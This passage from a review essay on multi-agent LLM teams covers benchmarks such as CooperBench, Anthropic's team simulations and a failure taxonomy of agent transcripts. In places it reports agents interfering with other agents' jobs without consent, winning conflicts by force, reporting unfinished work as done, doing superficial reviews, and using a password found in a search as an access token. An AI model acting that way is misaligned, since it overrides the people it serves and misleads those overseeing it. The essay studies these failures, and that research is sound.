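| Divergent architecture | The agents make incompatible design decisions, even if the merge is clean | 29.7% |
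| Repetition | Status messages repeat old information | 14.7% |
| Unresponsiveness | An agent leaves a direct question or request unanswered | 8.7% |
| Unverifiable claims | An agent reports a change that its partner can't check | 4.3% |
| Broken commitment | An agent reports promised work as done, but it is missing | 3.7% |
| Dependency access | Neither agent warns of a problem in how the merged files load one another | 1.7% |
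| Placeholder misuse | An agent connects its code differently from how the pair agreed | 1.5% |
| Parameter flow | One agent changes an interface and the other uses the old version | 1.3% |
| Timing dependency | The agents agree on an order of operations that the merged code doesn't follow | 1.1% |

In one case of divergent architecture, two agents were working on the Outlines library. One added functions for registering text filters, while the other rewrote a class in the same file and predicted that the merge would combine their changes cleanly. Git reported no conflicts, but the merged file lacked the new functions and the tests crashed on importing them. A clean merge is therefore poor evidence that two plans are compatible.

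Divergent architecture is the clearest form of plan divergence in the table. Together with the last four symptoms, which also involve parts that don't connect as expected, it makes up about 35% of the labels. Another third are work overlap, where the agents' plans clash over who does what. In one case, an agent warned its partner in capital letters not to add a particular section, but the partner added it anyway. The merge kept the partner's version, which contained a mistake.

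Repeating a message can't break a program, so a run labelled "repetition" must have failed for some other reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated itself in about 37% of conversations and GPT-5 in about 5%, yet their pairs succeeded about equally often.

The percentages also leave out many ordinary failures. The researchers labelled a failure as one of coordination only if the agents' messages gave evidence for it, and otherwise treated it as a coding failure. This rule could miss pairs that diverged silently, though the researchers didn't apply it entirely consistently, since their example of a dependency problem comes from a pair that sent no messages.

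To find what caused these symptoms, the researchers read 50 failed runs themselves. They attributed 42% to wrong expectations, where an agent had been told what its partner was doing but acted as though it weren't happening. They attributed 32% to commitments that an agent didn't keep or that its partner couldn't verify, and 26% to poor communication. With only 50 runs, each figure could easily be off by 12 points or more, so their order is uncertain.

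Expectations account for a large share of the failures, which matters more than the exact figure. In one run, agent A announced that it would call a function belonging to agent B, and B announced where it would insert the code. Both messages arrived, but the parts still didn't work together. It isn't clear that more messages would have helped. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training makes models less likely to rely on claims they can't verify, so an agent without access to its partner's files tends to disregard what the partner reports. They don't test this hypothesis.

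Broken commitments look much more common among the causes than among the symptoms, where they and unverifiable claims add up to 8%. The category is broader among the causes because it includes agents that never made a commitment specific enough to check. Joint commitment theory would require an agent that drops an agreed task for good reason to tell its partner. In CooperBench, an agent that wrongly believes it has done the task is just as damaging, but it doesn't know it has anything to report.

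### Planning early and offering a choice

Pairs that discussed their plans early had merge conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for pairs that did not. Planning first may help prevent conflicts, but this correlation does not establish that it does. Early planning may be more common when a task is easy to divide, or among stronger models that would have had fewer conflicts anyway. Questions are even harder to interpret. An agent has more reason to ask one after it notices an overlap, so a link between questions and conflicts could run in either direction. Telling a random half of the pairs to plan before editing would show whether early planning reduces conflicts. The experiment should also count successes, because fewer conflicts did not lead to more successes when the researchers removed the message tool.

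The successful runs contain a few examples of good, unprompted coordination. One pair had to add two new types, `IsHash` and `IsRegex`, to the same library. One agent noticed the overlap, checked the file and offered its partner two ways to split the work, specifying for each who would add which type and who would edit the shared list of exports. The partner picked the first, and they went ahead.

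Neither split was better, so the agents only had to pick one, and the offer left little room for misunderstanding. Khatua and colleagues found that such exchanges were rare and occurred mostly in successful runs, but they don't report how often pairs still failed after such an exchange.

### Newer models and shared code

Later experiments suggest that better models alone don't close the gap. ProKil, a member of the CooperBench project, tested GPT-5.5 on 50 of the tasks (*docs*, 2026). A project report then covered the full benchmark (CooperBench, 2026). Both used OpenAI's Codex as the coding agent. In the shared-git setting, the two agents could send messages and fetch and merge each other's code. In the led team, one agent also integrated both features, and the two shared a task list and a folder.

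| GPT-5.5 setting | ProKil, 50 tasks | CooperBench, full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | 26% | not tested |
| One agent | 48% | 56% |
| Two agents, shared git | 56% | 51% |
| Led team | 62% | 61% |

With messages alone, pairs again succeeded about half as often as one agent. Access to each other's code roughly doubled their success on the 50 tasks. This supports the idea that agents struggle most when they can't see what their partner has done. It is less clear whether pairs with shared git beat a single agent. They were 8 points ahead on the 50 tasks and 5 points behind on the full benchmark. In the project report's results for the same 50 tasks, they were 4 points behind, so the small sample is evidently noisy.

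In the full results with shared git, the two agents' changes conflicted in 56% of tasks, merged cleanly in 13% and were identical in 32%. CooperBench interprets the identical submissions as failures in which the agents copied each other until one feature disappeared. That must sometimes be wrong, because if only 13% of tasks merged cleanly and 51% passed, most of the successes came from identical submissions or from a single agent's version that already contained both features. ProKil describes such a run, in which both agents merged their work correctly and submitted the same 243 lines, but the scoring script at first marked them as failing.

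Among the shared-git pairs that failed, 72% never ran a test because the submitted code did not apply or crashed on import. The same was true of 87% of the led team's failures. The lead was good at combining conflicting changes, but the team had nobody to fix its mistakes when it combined them wrongly. After its teammate finished, the lead spent a median of about two minutes integrating the changes, roughly as long as the teammate's whole job took.

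Agents that work in sequence avoid the merge, since the second agent starts from the first agent's finished code. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) tried this with GPT-5.5 on 14 tasks chosen because their features overlapped heavily. Agents working in sequence solved five tasks, the same as a single agent. In the failures, the second agent had often broken the first agent's feature. When the first agent also left a short test that the second had to keep passing, the team solved eight. Two designs in which agents worked at the same time solved two and three.

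The gain of three tasks is encouraging but fragile, because the developers designed the test after studying failures on those same 14 tasks, and the method lost one task on each of two other sets. More generally, agreeing on where each agent will work may be only part of a plan. When a planner tried to assign separate regions of the code in advance, 12 of its 14 merges still conflicted, because the agents could not know which lines they would need until they had written the code.

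Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, judged 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks to be broken and excluded them, so the success rates above may be misleading as absolute figures. On 47 tasks that they considered valid, one Claude Opus 4.6 agent still solved more than a standard pair, 26 compared with 13. A pair using Relic, a system that turns working rules into checks that the software enforces, solved 28, but a lead of two tasks over the single agent is too small to show that two agents are better than one.

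### Peer review, mazes and robot arms

Teams compare better with single agents in Relic's main experiments, which cover ten long software projects, with three models and three runs of each project. The tests come in groups, and a team completes a group only if its shared code passes every test in it. A single agent that reflected on its work completed 8.2% of the groups, while a team of eight with peer review completed 16.0%. Peer review is closer to mutual critique than anything in CooperBench, but this comparison can't show that it helped, because the team also had seven more agents and used 13 times as many tokens.

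One of these teams also shows that a team can approve many individual changes and still fail to produce a working whole. It accepted 168 changes but merged only two sets of them into the shared code. In Relic's version of the same project, 118 were accepted and 76 merged.

Capable agents can also perform worse in pairs on tasks other than coding. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Davidson, Fourney and colleagues tested 32 models on mazes that two agents had to solve together, each with only part of the map. Many models that solved the mazes well alone did much worse with a partner, even when the partner was a copy of the same model. In mixed pairs, results often improved when the stronger agent started the conversation. The agents had to agree on moves but did not have to criticise each other's proposals, so this too is a test of communication.

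RoCoBench, which Mandi, Jain and Song introduced in *RoCo* (2023), comes closer to testing a plan before anyone relies on it. Language models controlling separate robot arms discuss a task and propose a joint plan. Software then checks whether each arm can reach its target and whether the arms would collide, and returns any failure to the models for another round of discussion. The models are old, but the design addresses a weakness of CooperBench, where agents learn whether their parts fit only when it is too late to change them. The collision checker also has the advantage over an agent critiquing a plan that it examines the whole plan, including the parts neither agent mentioned.

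## Simulations of large teams and of agents serving different people

A collision checker suits two robot arms that share one job and one small space. In ordinary use, a team may have dozens of agents that work for hours, and some may answer to different people. Two studies from 2026 simulate such teams.

Agents in such teams can act on incompatible plans for two reasons. Agents that share a goal may misunderstand each other, and debate can expose the misunderstanding. Agents that serve different users may also receive conflicting requests. If one user has asked for JSON and another for CSV, no single format satisfies both, even if the agents understand each other perfectly. The agents then need a fair way to choose, or somebody with the authority to choose for them.

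### Forty-five agents in search of software flaws

In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 copies of a model searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They had the same instructions, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was valid and new. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, while agents that searched alone, each in an assigned part of the code, found 21.

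The team also used about four times as many tokens, 27 million compared with 6.5 million, and it found roughly half of its flaws outside the core directories where the lone agents had to look. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. The totals slightly favour the team, at about five core flaws per million tokens compared with three, but 21 flaws are too few to conclude much from the difference. Anthropic also calls the methods largely complementary, because they had only 12 flaws in common. That seems generous to the lone agents, since the team also found more than half of the flaws they found.

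Reviewing another agent's finding is a form of mutual critique, and few experiments have tried this with so many agents. But Anthropic ran no team without peer review, so the effect of the reviews is unknown. The team may have done well because it could search wherever it liked, or because its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. A second team with the forum and the arbiter but no reviews would help separate these explanations, especially if the researchers counted the false reports that reached the arbiter.

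Searching for flaws also puts little strain on plan coherence. If one agent misses a flaw, the other agents' findings are still valid.

### Twelve hours building a game

Anthropic then gave teams of 10 to 80 agents a job whose parts depend on one another. Each team had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy browser game. The agents shared a forum and a code repository, and they proposed changes to the code by opening pull requests, which the team could merge into the main version. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that each team merged, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

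Teams of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents merged a much smaller share of their work as the teams grew. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 team opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 team opened 980, but both merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so few conflicts could arise. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code.

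Dividing a program by file is a sensible way to avoid conflicting edits, but it doesn't guarantee that the files work together. In CooperBench, a clean merge produced code that crashed. Anthropic's two measures can't show whether the same thing happened here. The finished games can't show this either, because with every model they ran at unplayable speeds and had inscrutable interfaces. Anthropic blames poor taste, which would spoil a game even if its parts worked together. Neither prescribing roles nor putting one agent in charge as chief executive made much difference.

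Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of this experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time each created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". This helps when agents need to match, as with a file format, but hurts when they need to make different choices. When Anthropic asked each agent on another team to build something impressive, more than half made either a ray tracer, which renders images, or a compiler. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, though they could have warned one another.

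### Facts scattered across four agents

A third experiment tested whether discussion brings out facts that only one agent has. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and together these favoured the better option. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

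Most of these groups did worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. Discussion may still have helped even the weaker groups, because each agent started with evidence that favored the wrong answer, and a vote before any discussion would probably have been wrong almost every time. Anthropic compared the groups only with a fully informed agent, which shows how much information the groups failed to share or use but not whether discussion helped.

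In a team making a plan, only one agent might have the information that the importer can't read nested records. Critique can correct the plan only if that agent mentions this and the others take it seriously after they have begun to agree.

However, telling agents to take a lone dissenter more seriously has a drawback. In a related test, an agent made decisions such as choosing a route, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. An agent that trusts every unusual report would do better on the hiring task and worse on this one. Mythos 5 did well on both, so it seems to have been better at judging which reports to believe, rather than just more or less trusting.

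### One agent for each user

All of those teams had a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents whose users want different things from one limited resource. They compared a coordinator, which is a single agent that serves every user, with two kinds of team in which each user has a separate agent. The agents can message one another in a communicating team but not in a silent one. They didn't have to criticise one another's proposals, so the study tests communication in general.

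In the shared-budget setting, 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent that manages their overnight computing jobs. In one scenario, four researchers want to use 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's jobs need 72 million and provide evidence for a product launch review on Monday. Rosa's need 90 million for an experiment with no set date, and she says Friday is fine. The jobs start automatically, so if no agent cancels anything, the budget can run out with much of the work half finished. Splitting the budget equally isn't much better, because 25 million tokens each may not complete even the first stage of Rosa's two-stage job.

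The researchers scored each arrangement by the value of the jobs it completed. Opus 5 reached 64% of the best possible result as a coordinator, 30% as a communicating team and 7% as a silent team. Sonnet 5 reached 32%, 12% and 2%. Messages helped both models, but the communicating teams still scored less than half as high as a single decision-maker.

Some of this gap comes from the agents' instructions. The coordinator's instructions end with "Do your best for everyone", while each team agent heard only from its own user. An agent that protects its user's unimportant jobs is loyal to that user but lowers the group's score. Loyalty doesn't explain why more agents stayed idle in larger teams, though. As communicating teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol.

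GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a good group score doesn't mean that the agents agreed on anything.

Adding a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points, whether the lead controlled the jobs or only gave advice. In teams of four and eight, a lead told to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator. However, every lead was also told to spend the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, and the coordinator was not, so this instruction may have mattered as much as having a lead.

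### A lead or a list of priorities

The release-queue setting gives a better idea of which mattered. Four agents each have to fix a piece of code and merge it before a deadline, but the shared test machines can't test all four fixes in time. Here the agents share a goal, because their notes tell them to merge the most valuable set of changes. The table shows the value merged as a percentage of the best feasible plan, averaged over three scenarios.

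| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 92% | 93% |
| Communicating team | 81% | 78% |
| Team told to agree on an order by value | 84% | 80% |
| Team given the right order | 96% | 83% |
| Team given the order and told to drop the last change | 81% | 98% |
| Lead and team given the order | 76% | 83% |
| Lead and team given the order, with the lead dropping the last change | 97% | 97% |

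Ordinary teams merged valuable changes first in only 19% to 49% of pairs, no better than a random order. In the hardest scenario, adding a lead without guidance lowered the score from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. A lead evidently doesn't help without guidance on what to prioritise, which may also be why the chief executives in Anthropic's game teams made so little difference.

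The instruction to agree on an order is the closest this study comes to making agents work out a joint plan, and it raised results by only two or three points. Opus 5 teams reached 96% when they also had a rule that defined a change's value as the harm to the user if it missed the deadline. The rule also told agents not to search the code's history for reasons to rate their own change lower. This suggests that Opus 5 teams had been ranking the changes by the wrong standard, which is a shared error more than a failure to coordinate. With the same rule, Sonnet 5 teams reached only 85%.

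The remedies that worked best showed every agent the same decision before the work began. Most of these figures come from about five runs per scenario. The instruction to drop the last change helped Sonnet 5 a great deal but eliminated Opus 5's gain, so wording that suits one model may not suit another.

### When messages made the team worse

In the clinic setting, urgent patients ring a fully booked practice. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment and rebook the displaced patient. Each caller has a separate agent, so teams have 17 to 52 agents. In half the scenarios a patient gives all the relevant facts in one call, and in the other half they come out over two to five calls. For instance, a patient on the blood thinner warfarin may need a test on the day they start a new antibiotic, but an agent might learn of the antibiotic only when a relative rings about something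 else.

Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81.0% of urgent patients when silent and 69.5% when they exchanged messages. Qwen3.8-max teams also did better when silent, with 80.9% compared to 76.5%. Of the five models, only GPT-5.6-terra did better with messages, by about three points.

The agents in these teams could still share information through a common calendar and the notes that others had left on a patient's record. In CooperBench too, pairs did much better when they could see each other's code than when they could only be told about it. Paliskara and colleagues don't establish why direct messages made Opus 5 worse.

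When communicating Opus 5 teams failed patients whose facts were scattered, they often had the necessary information. One agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of these cases, and the agent handling the patient had them by its last action in 57%. That agent often booked a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment.

Every team agent then received three instructions: do not pass an urgent patient on to an alternative, act on information that comes through another caller, and make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. The coordinators reached 84.3% and 74.2%, but they did not receive these instructions, so the result doesn't prove that teams are better. Two of the three instructions concern how to handle a patient, not how to work with colleagues, which suggests that much of what looked like poor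 coordination was reluctance to act.

### Delivered but unread

In the last setting, which comes closer to plan divergence, 4 to 16 people share a food order or a trip booking, and one makes a special request, such as having only a side dish. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as communicating teams did.

In 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request or already represented the person who made the request. But the request was in that agent's context when it placed the order or booking only 47% to 67% of the time. Agents that had the request in context honoured it in 56% to 68% of runs, compared with 19% to 36% for agents without it. This differs from the problem Halpern and Moses describe, in which generals can't be sure their messengers will arrive, because these agents often placed the order while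 the message was still waiting in their mailbox.

Paliskara and colleagues took runs in which Claude teams had failed and repeated them with various remedies.

| Change in the repeated run | Opus 5 runs that now succeeded | Sonnet 5 runs that now succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The agent must read all messages before ordering | 73.1% | 62.3% |
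| The same, plus notes on each item and acknowledgements | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Nearly half of Opus 5's failures disappeared when the researchers tried again, so the first row is an important baseline for the others. Compared with it, adding a lead gave no improvement, while requiring agents to read messages first recovered about 30 points. The software enforces this requirement, so it works even if an agent is careless. Agents could ignore the house rules against ordering early and overriding colleagues, and Claude teams given those rules scored well below the coordinator.

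The comparisons with silent teams in these simulations, like those in CooperBench, don't isolate the effect of critique. The simulations can show that a failure occurs, how much better a single agent does on the same task, and whether a remedy beats an unchanged rerun. Measuring what critique adds would require a fourth arrangement, in which agents may send facts and requests but may not comment on one another's proposals.

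### Goals that no plan can satisfy

Users who want different meals can usually find an order they all accept. Anthropic also tested a case where no such compromise was possible. It told three copies of one model, none of which knew about the others, to rewrite the same program, each in a different language.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent won by force or the conflict wasn't settled within the four hours. Even the more capable models didn't always start peacefully, as some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were first settled by force and reached a truce only later.

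A truce stops the damage, but the agents still have to choose one of the three languages for the program. In several Mythos 5 runs, two agents conceded to the third and gave up what their users had asked for. In others, agents asked a human to step in, which seems better because the instructions caused the conflict. Counting these runs as failures of debate would blame the agents for a contradiction that no discussion could remove.

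### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Some very large teams succeed. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by proving that a fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents needed 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

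OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could communicate only with each other. It asked some groups to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, and it encouraged a variety of approaches. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, OpenAI moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Later it used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on in new prompts, including to the group that found the proof.

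Within a group there was much less structure. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, explained the approach in an interview translated into Chinese in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%* (林, 2026). An agent can message another at any time, and the message goes straight into the recipient's context. OpenAI trained the agents to be highly cooperative but left them to organise themselves, and they formed a hierarchy with something like middle managers.

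The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. For 10,000 agents, that is around 270 messages each, or three an hour. They evidently spent most of their effort on the mathematics. OpenAI doesn't say how much they criticised one another's work.

Brown attributes the result mainly to the strength of the model and would give less than 10% of the credit to the use of many agents. OpenAI has an interest in praising its model, but Brown specializes in teams of agents, which makes his low estimate more believable. The estimate is untested because OpenAI hasn't tried the problem with a single agent, and Brown told Dwarkesh Patel in Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*, that "we don't have very good science" on teams of this size. In OpenAI's smaller tests, four agents finished some tasks in half the time at twice the cost.

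The way OpenAI set up the search made many disagreements harmless. One group could try to prove a statement while another tried to disprove it, because only one had to succeed and nobody had to merge their work. But the parts of the successful proof depend on one another at least as much as the parts of a program do, because several quantities that grow without limit must cancel precisely. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether many agents made their parts fit or a few agents assembled the whole. Either way, a very large team produced a coherent result, so size alone doesn't make incompatible plans inevitable.

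Large teams have also succeeded at less exact work. Fortune (2026) reports that the software company Cursor organised hundreds of agents as planners, workers and judges to build a web browser, and found that the agents could mostly keep the project on course for days. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams achieved more than single agents but behaved less ethically.

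The best controlled evidence that communication helps comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), which compared communicating agents with the same number of independent ones. The communicating agents had no set roles and shared their discoveries through a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a communicating team solved as many puzzles as a group of independent agents four times its size, and its advantage grew as the team got larger. On another task, shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits, four communicating GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution was 2,461 bytes.

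In these tasks, one agent's breakthrough helps all the others, and every agent can see whether a new version is better than the last. Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or there is no clear measure of progress. File size in bytes and a proof checker's verdict are both clear measures, but the teams that built fantasy games for 12 hours had no comparable one.

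## Failure records and reports from systems in use

Controlled comparisons are rare outside research. When a team of agents fails in ordinary use, its developers usually have only the transcript, and outsiders have only what the company chooses to publish. These records can show that a type of failure happens and how it unfolds. They are weaker evidence of how often it happens, and they seldom show whether debate caused or prevented it.

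### How researchers read a transcript

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 transcripts from seven open-source frameworks for running teams of agents. The teams wrote programs, solved mathematics problems and did general tasks such as web research. The researchers set these tasks themselves, so the transcripts do not come from customers' use of the frameworks.

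Six experts began with about 150 transcripts, which averaged more than 15,000 lines. They started without a list of failures, noted whatever seemed to go wrong, compared each note with earlier ones, and stopped when further reading turned up no new types of failure. Three experts then independently labelled five transcripts in each of three rounds, discussing their disagreements and rewriting the definitions after each round. Their agreement in the final rounds was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In a fairer test, on two frameworks that had not been used to write the definitions, agreement was 0.79.

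OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. It missed 23% of the failures the experts had found, and 17% of the labels it assigned were ones the experts had not assigned to the same transcript. Its 94% accuracy sounds better than these error rates because most labels don't apply to most transcripts. The reported figures imply that a program that never flagged a failure would have been about 84% accurate.

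### Fourteen types of failure

The final list has 14 failure types in three groups. Its percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all labels, not of runs. The last two columns of the table give the share of each model's 200 runs that had each failure, for two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the much weaker CodeLlama-7b. These shares combine counts that Cemri and colleagues report.

| Group | Type | Share of labels | Qwen runs | CodeLlama runs |
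|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% | 23.5% | 85% |
| | Disobeying an assigned role | 1.5% | 2.5% | 28.5% |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7% | 65.5% | 98% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% | 0.5% | 34.5% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | 1% | 29.5% |
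| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | 2.5% | 15.5% |
| | Drifting from the task | 7.4% | 4.5% | 66.5% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% | 0% | 1% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | 7% | 41% |
| | Mismatch between reasoning and action | 13.2% | 18% | 55.5% |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% | 24% | 25.5% |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% | 33.5% | 61% |
| | Incorrect checks | 9.1% | 22% | 62.5% |

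None of the 14 failure types is plan divergence. Two agents could write incompatible halves of a program without either committing any of the listed failures. However, four of the types describe ways plans might diverge, and together they make up about 23% of the labels.

An agent withholds information when it has information that could affect another agent's decision and doesn't share it. In one run, a phone agent didn't tell its supervisor what format a username had to take, and the supervisor's logins kept failing. The supervisor could have asked for the format, but failing to ask when information is unclear or incomplete is a separate type of failure. In another run, a music agent requested an access token, the supervisor searched the account passwords, and the team used a password as the token.

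Ignoring input means disregarding what another agent contributes. One transcript contains a milder version of this, although it is labelled as withholding information and disobeying a role. An agent responsible for running code said its output was only an example, but the planner thanked it for running the tests.

More than half of the 23% comes from mismatches between reasoning and action, in which an agent reasons toward one action but takes another. The label doesn't distinguish agents that broke a commitment to other agents from agents that only contradicted their own private reasoning.

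The low figure for withheld information may partly reflect how hard withholding is to detect, since a reader has to know what one agent knew and what the other needed. Cemri and colleagues point out that missing information can also mean that the recipient ignored a message or lost it from its context.

The overall percentages depend heavily on which systems the collection includes. CodeLlama agents ignored one another in 41% of runs and Qwen agents in 7%, so leaving out one weak model could change the ranking. More than a third of the transcripts come from a mathematics set-up with just two agents. One of its printed examples is hardly a failure of teamwork between two reasoning agents, because the first agent keeps sending the same instruction to continue, even after the second has explained that the problem lacks the information needed to solve it.

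Failure labels also appear in successful runs. For ChatDev and MetaGPT, two frameworks that simulate software companies, the reported rates are consistent with 30 runs each, of which 10 succeeded for ChatDev and 12 for MetaGPT. On those counts, ChatDev averaged 1.0 labels per successful run and 1.35 per failed run, and MetaGPT averaged 1.1 and 1.3. Failing to ask for clarification occurred in one successful run and one failed run of each framework. Cemri and colleagues describe withholding information as almost exclusive to failed runs and probably fatal, but on the same counts this claim is based on only one failed run per framework.

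### Whether teams with reviewers failed less

ChatDev has agents that review and test the programmer's code, and MetaGPT has one that verifies it. Cemri and colleagues found fewer failures in these two frameworks than in most others and concluded that explicit checks help. They also warn against comparing the frameworks' performance, because the tasks differed. They deliberately gave ChatDev and MetaGPT fairly easy programs to write, such as tic-tac-toe, while another framework, HyperAgent, had to fix bugs in real software.

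Comparing the two frameworks on the same tasks removes that problem. ChatDev puts more weight on review, and MetaGPT had 1.56 times as many verification failures as ChatDev when both used GPT-4o. The gap was larger with Qwen, where MetaGPT had 130 verification-failure labels and ChatDev had 29, over 100 runs each. With CodeLlama, ChatDev had more, with 161 to MetaGPT's 137. ChatDev also had more failures of other kinds. Its Qwen agents repeated steps in 96 of 100 runs and didn't recognise when to stop in 94. The frameworks differ in too many ways to attribute these results to the reviewers.

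Adding a reviewing agent doesn't guarantee a thorough review, either. Many reviewing agents checked only that the code compiled or had no notes marking unfinished work, despite instructions to be thorough. One ChatDev chess program passed its reviews even though no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

Two small experiments give better evidence. ChatDev succeeded on 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%) before any changes, 11 (34.4%) with clearer role instructions, and 13 (40.6%) when the team kept revising until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that every review had been addressed. With so few tasks, the gains could be luck, and the revising team also had more chances to fix its work.

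The second experiment used 200 mathematics problems and repeated each condition six times. With GPT-4, the original two agents scored 84.75%, and a new prompt telling them to check the solution before answering raised this to 89.75%. Adding a third agent as a verifier, which could send the others back for more debate, gave 85.5%. With GPT-4o, the new prompt and the verifier each raised the score by nearly five points. The verifier did not beat the self-checking prompt with either model. Similarly, agents in the exam experiments often gained as much from revising alone.

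### Judging a debate that has no right answer

Cemri and colleagues could usually check whether a program ran or an answer was correct. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) developed measures for debates where nobody can check the conclusion. The agents played city-planning stakeholders or political figures and rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They read one another's ratings and reasons and revised their own for up to five rounds. A separate model scored the quality of each agent's reasoning from 0 to 1, so that unexplained changes of mind would count for little.

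An agent is responsive if its new rating is closer than its old one to the other agents' average rating in the previous round. Pitre and colleagues measure domination by counting how often other agents move towards a given agent's earlier rating, weighting each move by the quality of its reasoning. The asymmetry is 1 − H(p)/log A, where A is the number of agents, p_a is agent a's share of this influence, and H(p) = −Σ p_a log p_a. It is 0 when all agents have equal influence and 1 when one agent has all of it. Three agents with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% score 0.42.

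Premature convergence lowers a measure called balance. Apart from a small constant that avoids division by zero, balance is (1 − C_max/C_total)(1 − V/(T − 2)). Here C_total is the fall in the standard deviation of the ratings over the whole debate, C_max is the largest fall in one round, and V is the number of times the ratings switch between spreading out and drawing together over T rounds. A group that resolves its disagreement in four equal steps over five rounds scores 0.75, while a group that resolves it all in one step scores 0.

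These measures fall when the faults they target are introduced. Telling agents to ignore one another cut responsiveness by 79%, making one agent dominate cut equality of influence by 83%, and forcing early agreement cut balance by 76%. People shown two transcripts preferred the one with the higher combined score 70% to 75% of the time, while whether a debate reached consensus predicted their choice barely better than chance. The match between scores and preferences is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers told people to consider engagement, responsiveness, fair influence and coherence, which are nearly the same qualities the measures capture.

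Pitre and colleagues also tried the measures on 100 MMLU-Pro questions. When most agents began with a wrong answer, debates with high scores reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores. Part of this gap may arise because a group that starts out wrong can recover only if an agent changes its answer, and changing answers raises two of the scores.

A more basic problem for planning is that the measures don't check whether the agents' plans fit together. Suppose agent A rates a proposal 2, agent B rates it −2, and they swap positions in every round, always with good reasons. Both are fully responsive and equally influential. Their spread never changes, so their balance is a perfect 1, yet they never agree. If two agents immediately settle on JSON because either format would do, their balance is 0. Pitre and colleagues designed the measures for discussions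 among stakeholders who deserve an equal say, where quick agreement is suspicious, but a team choosing a file format also needs compatible plans.

### Cognition and Anthropic change their advice

Companies that build agents see far more failures than academic researchers do. In June 2025, two of these companies seemed to reach opposite conclusions about multi-agent systems. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), written for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, advised against them. The next day, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a successful team of agents.

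Yan argues that "actions carry implicit decisions". Suppose one agent builds the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird and another builds the bird. The first produces scenery that belongs in Super Mario, and the second produces a bird that moves the wrong way. Giving both agents the original request doesn't solve this, because the request leaves the visual style open and neither agent can see what the other is choosing. Yan therefore recommends a single agent that does everything in sequence, so that each decision can account for all the earlier ones.

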